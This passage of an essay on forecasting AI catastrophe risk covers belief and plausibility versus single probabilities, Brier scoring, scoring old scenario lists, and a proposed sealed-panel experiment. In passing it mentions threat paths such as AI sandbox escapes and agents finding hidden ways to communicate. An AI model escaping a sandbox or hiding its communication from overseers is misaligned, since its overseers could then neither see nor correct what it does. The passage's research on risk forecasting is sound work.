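Applied to AI, the scheme divides an expert's view into evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I), which together make 100 per cent. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N). He uses this to show that two people with very different probabilities could have the same evidence for a catastrophe. The figures below are his illustration, built around the forecasts of the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project:

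| | Sceptic | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a catastrophe (belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Evidence against | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |

These two people should discuss why one of them thinks there is a great deal of evidence against catastrophe. Arguing about the case for it would waste their time. Lohn accepts that nobody asked the real participants the questions that would show whether they think like this.

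The probabilities in the table also depend heavily on the formula, which assumes that the unknown evidence would divide in the same way as the known evidence. If the unknown part were split evenly instead, the sceptic's probability would be about 25 per cent and the concerned person's about 50 per cent. Their disagreement would shrink from 250-fold to twofold without either of them changing their mind.

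#### The case for a single number

Defenders of probability can reply that a decision needs one number. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if the star comes up. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of a star is above 30 per cent. A belief of 17 per cent and a plausibility of 67 per cent do not settle whether to buy it. If the company does buy it, it is acting as though the chance were at least 30 per cent, so it might as well say so and let others challenge the figure.

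Stated probabilities can be scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event is a die landing on a star, a forecast of one in three scores about 0.11 when there is no star and 0.44 when there is one. A lower average over many rolls is better. A pair of numbers is harder to score, because someone who always answered "belief 0, plausibility 100" would never be wrong but would give no information.

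Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, because experts have had more practice with probabilities, although he also sees reasons they might be more accurate. He concedes too that the rules for combining experts' views can give different results. If two experts give a catastrophe 15 and 20 per cent and count everything else as evidence against it, one standard rule gives a combined belief and plausibility of 4.2 per cent, while another gives a belief of 3 per cent and a plausibility of 32 per cent. If the experts instead count everything else as ignorance, the combined belief is 32 per cent and the plausibility is 100 per cent.

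The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and to add two questions, about how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. His main aim is to communicate risk better, and he doesn't promise greater accuracy. The scoring argument is strongest where forecasts can be checked against outcomes, which isn't possible for a unique catastrophe. A panel could give one probability for every question that will resolve soon, and add the evidence for and against wherever its estimate reflects mostly ignorance. Knowing how much the evidence leaves open is useful even to someone who decides by probability, since it can be a reason to gather more evidence before deciding.

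### Checking old lists against new events

A group can check a list of failure paths without probabilities by waiting to see whether the list included what happened. Mouynes (2026) did this for 135 year-ahead outlooks in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*. Only 16 per cent named the event that later moved markets.

It is hard to know whether 16 per cent is bad without knowing how well guessing would do. An outlook that named five of fifty possible dangers at random would include the decisive event 10 per cent of the time. A longer list would do better by luck alone, and so would a vaguer one, because a prediction like "tension in the Middle East" is safe for almost any year.

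In AI, the best-known example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Nardo (2026) reports in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the scenario's technical forecasts held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, but that its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Threat models usually need both kinds of forecast, so a panel may be right about what a model can do and wrong about how a government or a rival company will react.

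One scenario that came true is weak evidence about how its author worked, because people revisit successful predictions and forget most of the others. Hindsight also affects how people read an old list of scenarios after an incident. Someone who knows about July's break-in at Hugging Face can easily read it into any list that mentions sandboxes.

### An experiment that would settle more

Randomly assigning panels to rules, and sealing their lists before anything happens, would remove most of these problems. It could work as follows:

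1. Researchers recruit panels of five with a similar mix of specialists. They assign some at random to free discussion and the others to a particular rule, such as a pre-mortem or separate estimates. Every panel gets the same hours and the same file on an AI system that a company is about to test or release.
2. Each panel writes up to 20 failure paths, saying for each one who or what causes the harm, by which steps and under which conditions. It also gives the probability that an incident matching the path will happen within 18 months.
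3. An outside body dates and seals the lists.
4. As incidents occur, a separate team describes them without having seen any list. After 18 months, two people who don't know which panel followed which rule decide independently which paths match which incidents.

The limit of 20 paths stops panels from scoring higher by writing longer lists. To catch vague paths, the researchers could compare each list with incidents from an unrelated system. A panel that matches eight of 20 real incidents and six of 20 unrelated ones has mostly written generalities. A panel that matches six real incidents and one unrelated one has done much better. The researchers could also compute a Brier score from the panels' probabilities to see whether a rule improves lists, estimates or both.

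The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that panels using free discussion anticipate 30 per cent of incidents on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between panels, and that a rule raises this to 40 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 36 panels of five people using the rule and another 36 using free discussion, or 360 people in total. Testing all six methods against free discussion at once would take about 1,260 people, and the largest Delphi study of AI risk recruited 272, so it would make sense to begin with one or two inexpensive rules.

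The incidents would also need to come from several AI systems. If one system produced nearly all of them, and most were sandbox escapes, one discussion rule might do best only because its panels included more security engineers.

Sealing the lists creates an ethical problem, because a panel might describe a danger that the company could fix. The researchers could give the company all the paths at once, without showing which panel wrote which. Any incident the company then prevented would count toward no panel's score, so the comparison would stay fair. But companies would probably fix the paths that many panels had found, leaving the incidents that are hardest to foresee. The researchers should also record which paths led to a fix, since preventing an incident is better than predicting it.

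The most serious limitation is that 18 months of incidents will mostly be small failures, and a rule that helps people foresee those might not help with a catastrophe. Scoring each step of a path would reduce this problem a little. If a panel's path to a disaster begins with agents finding a hidden way to communicate, and agents do so in a harmless test, the panel was right about the first step. The test wouldn't show whether the last step was realistic, but the researchers could see which rules help panels get the early steps right.
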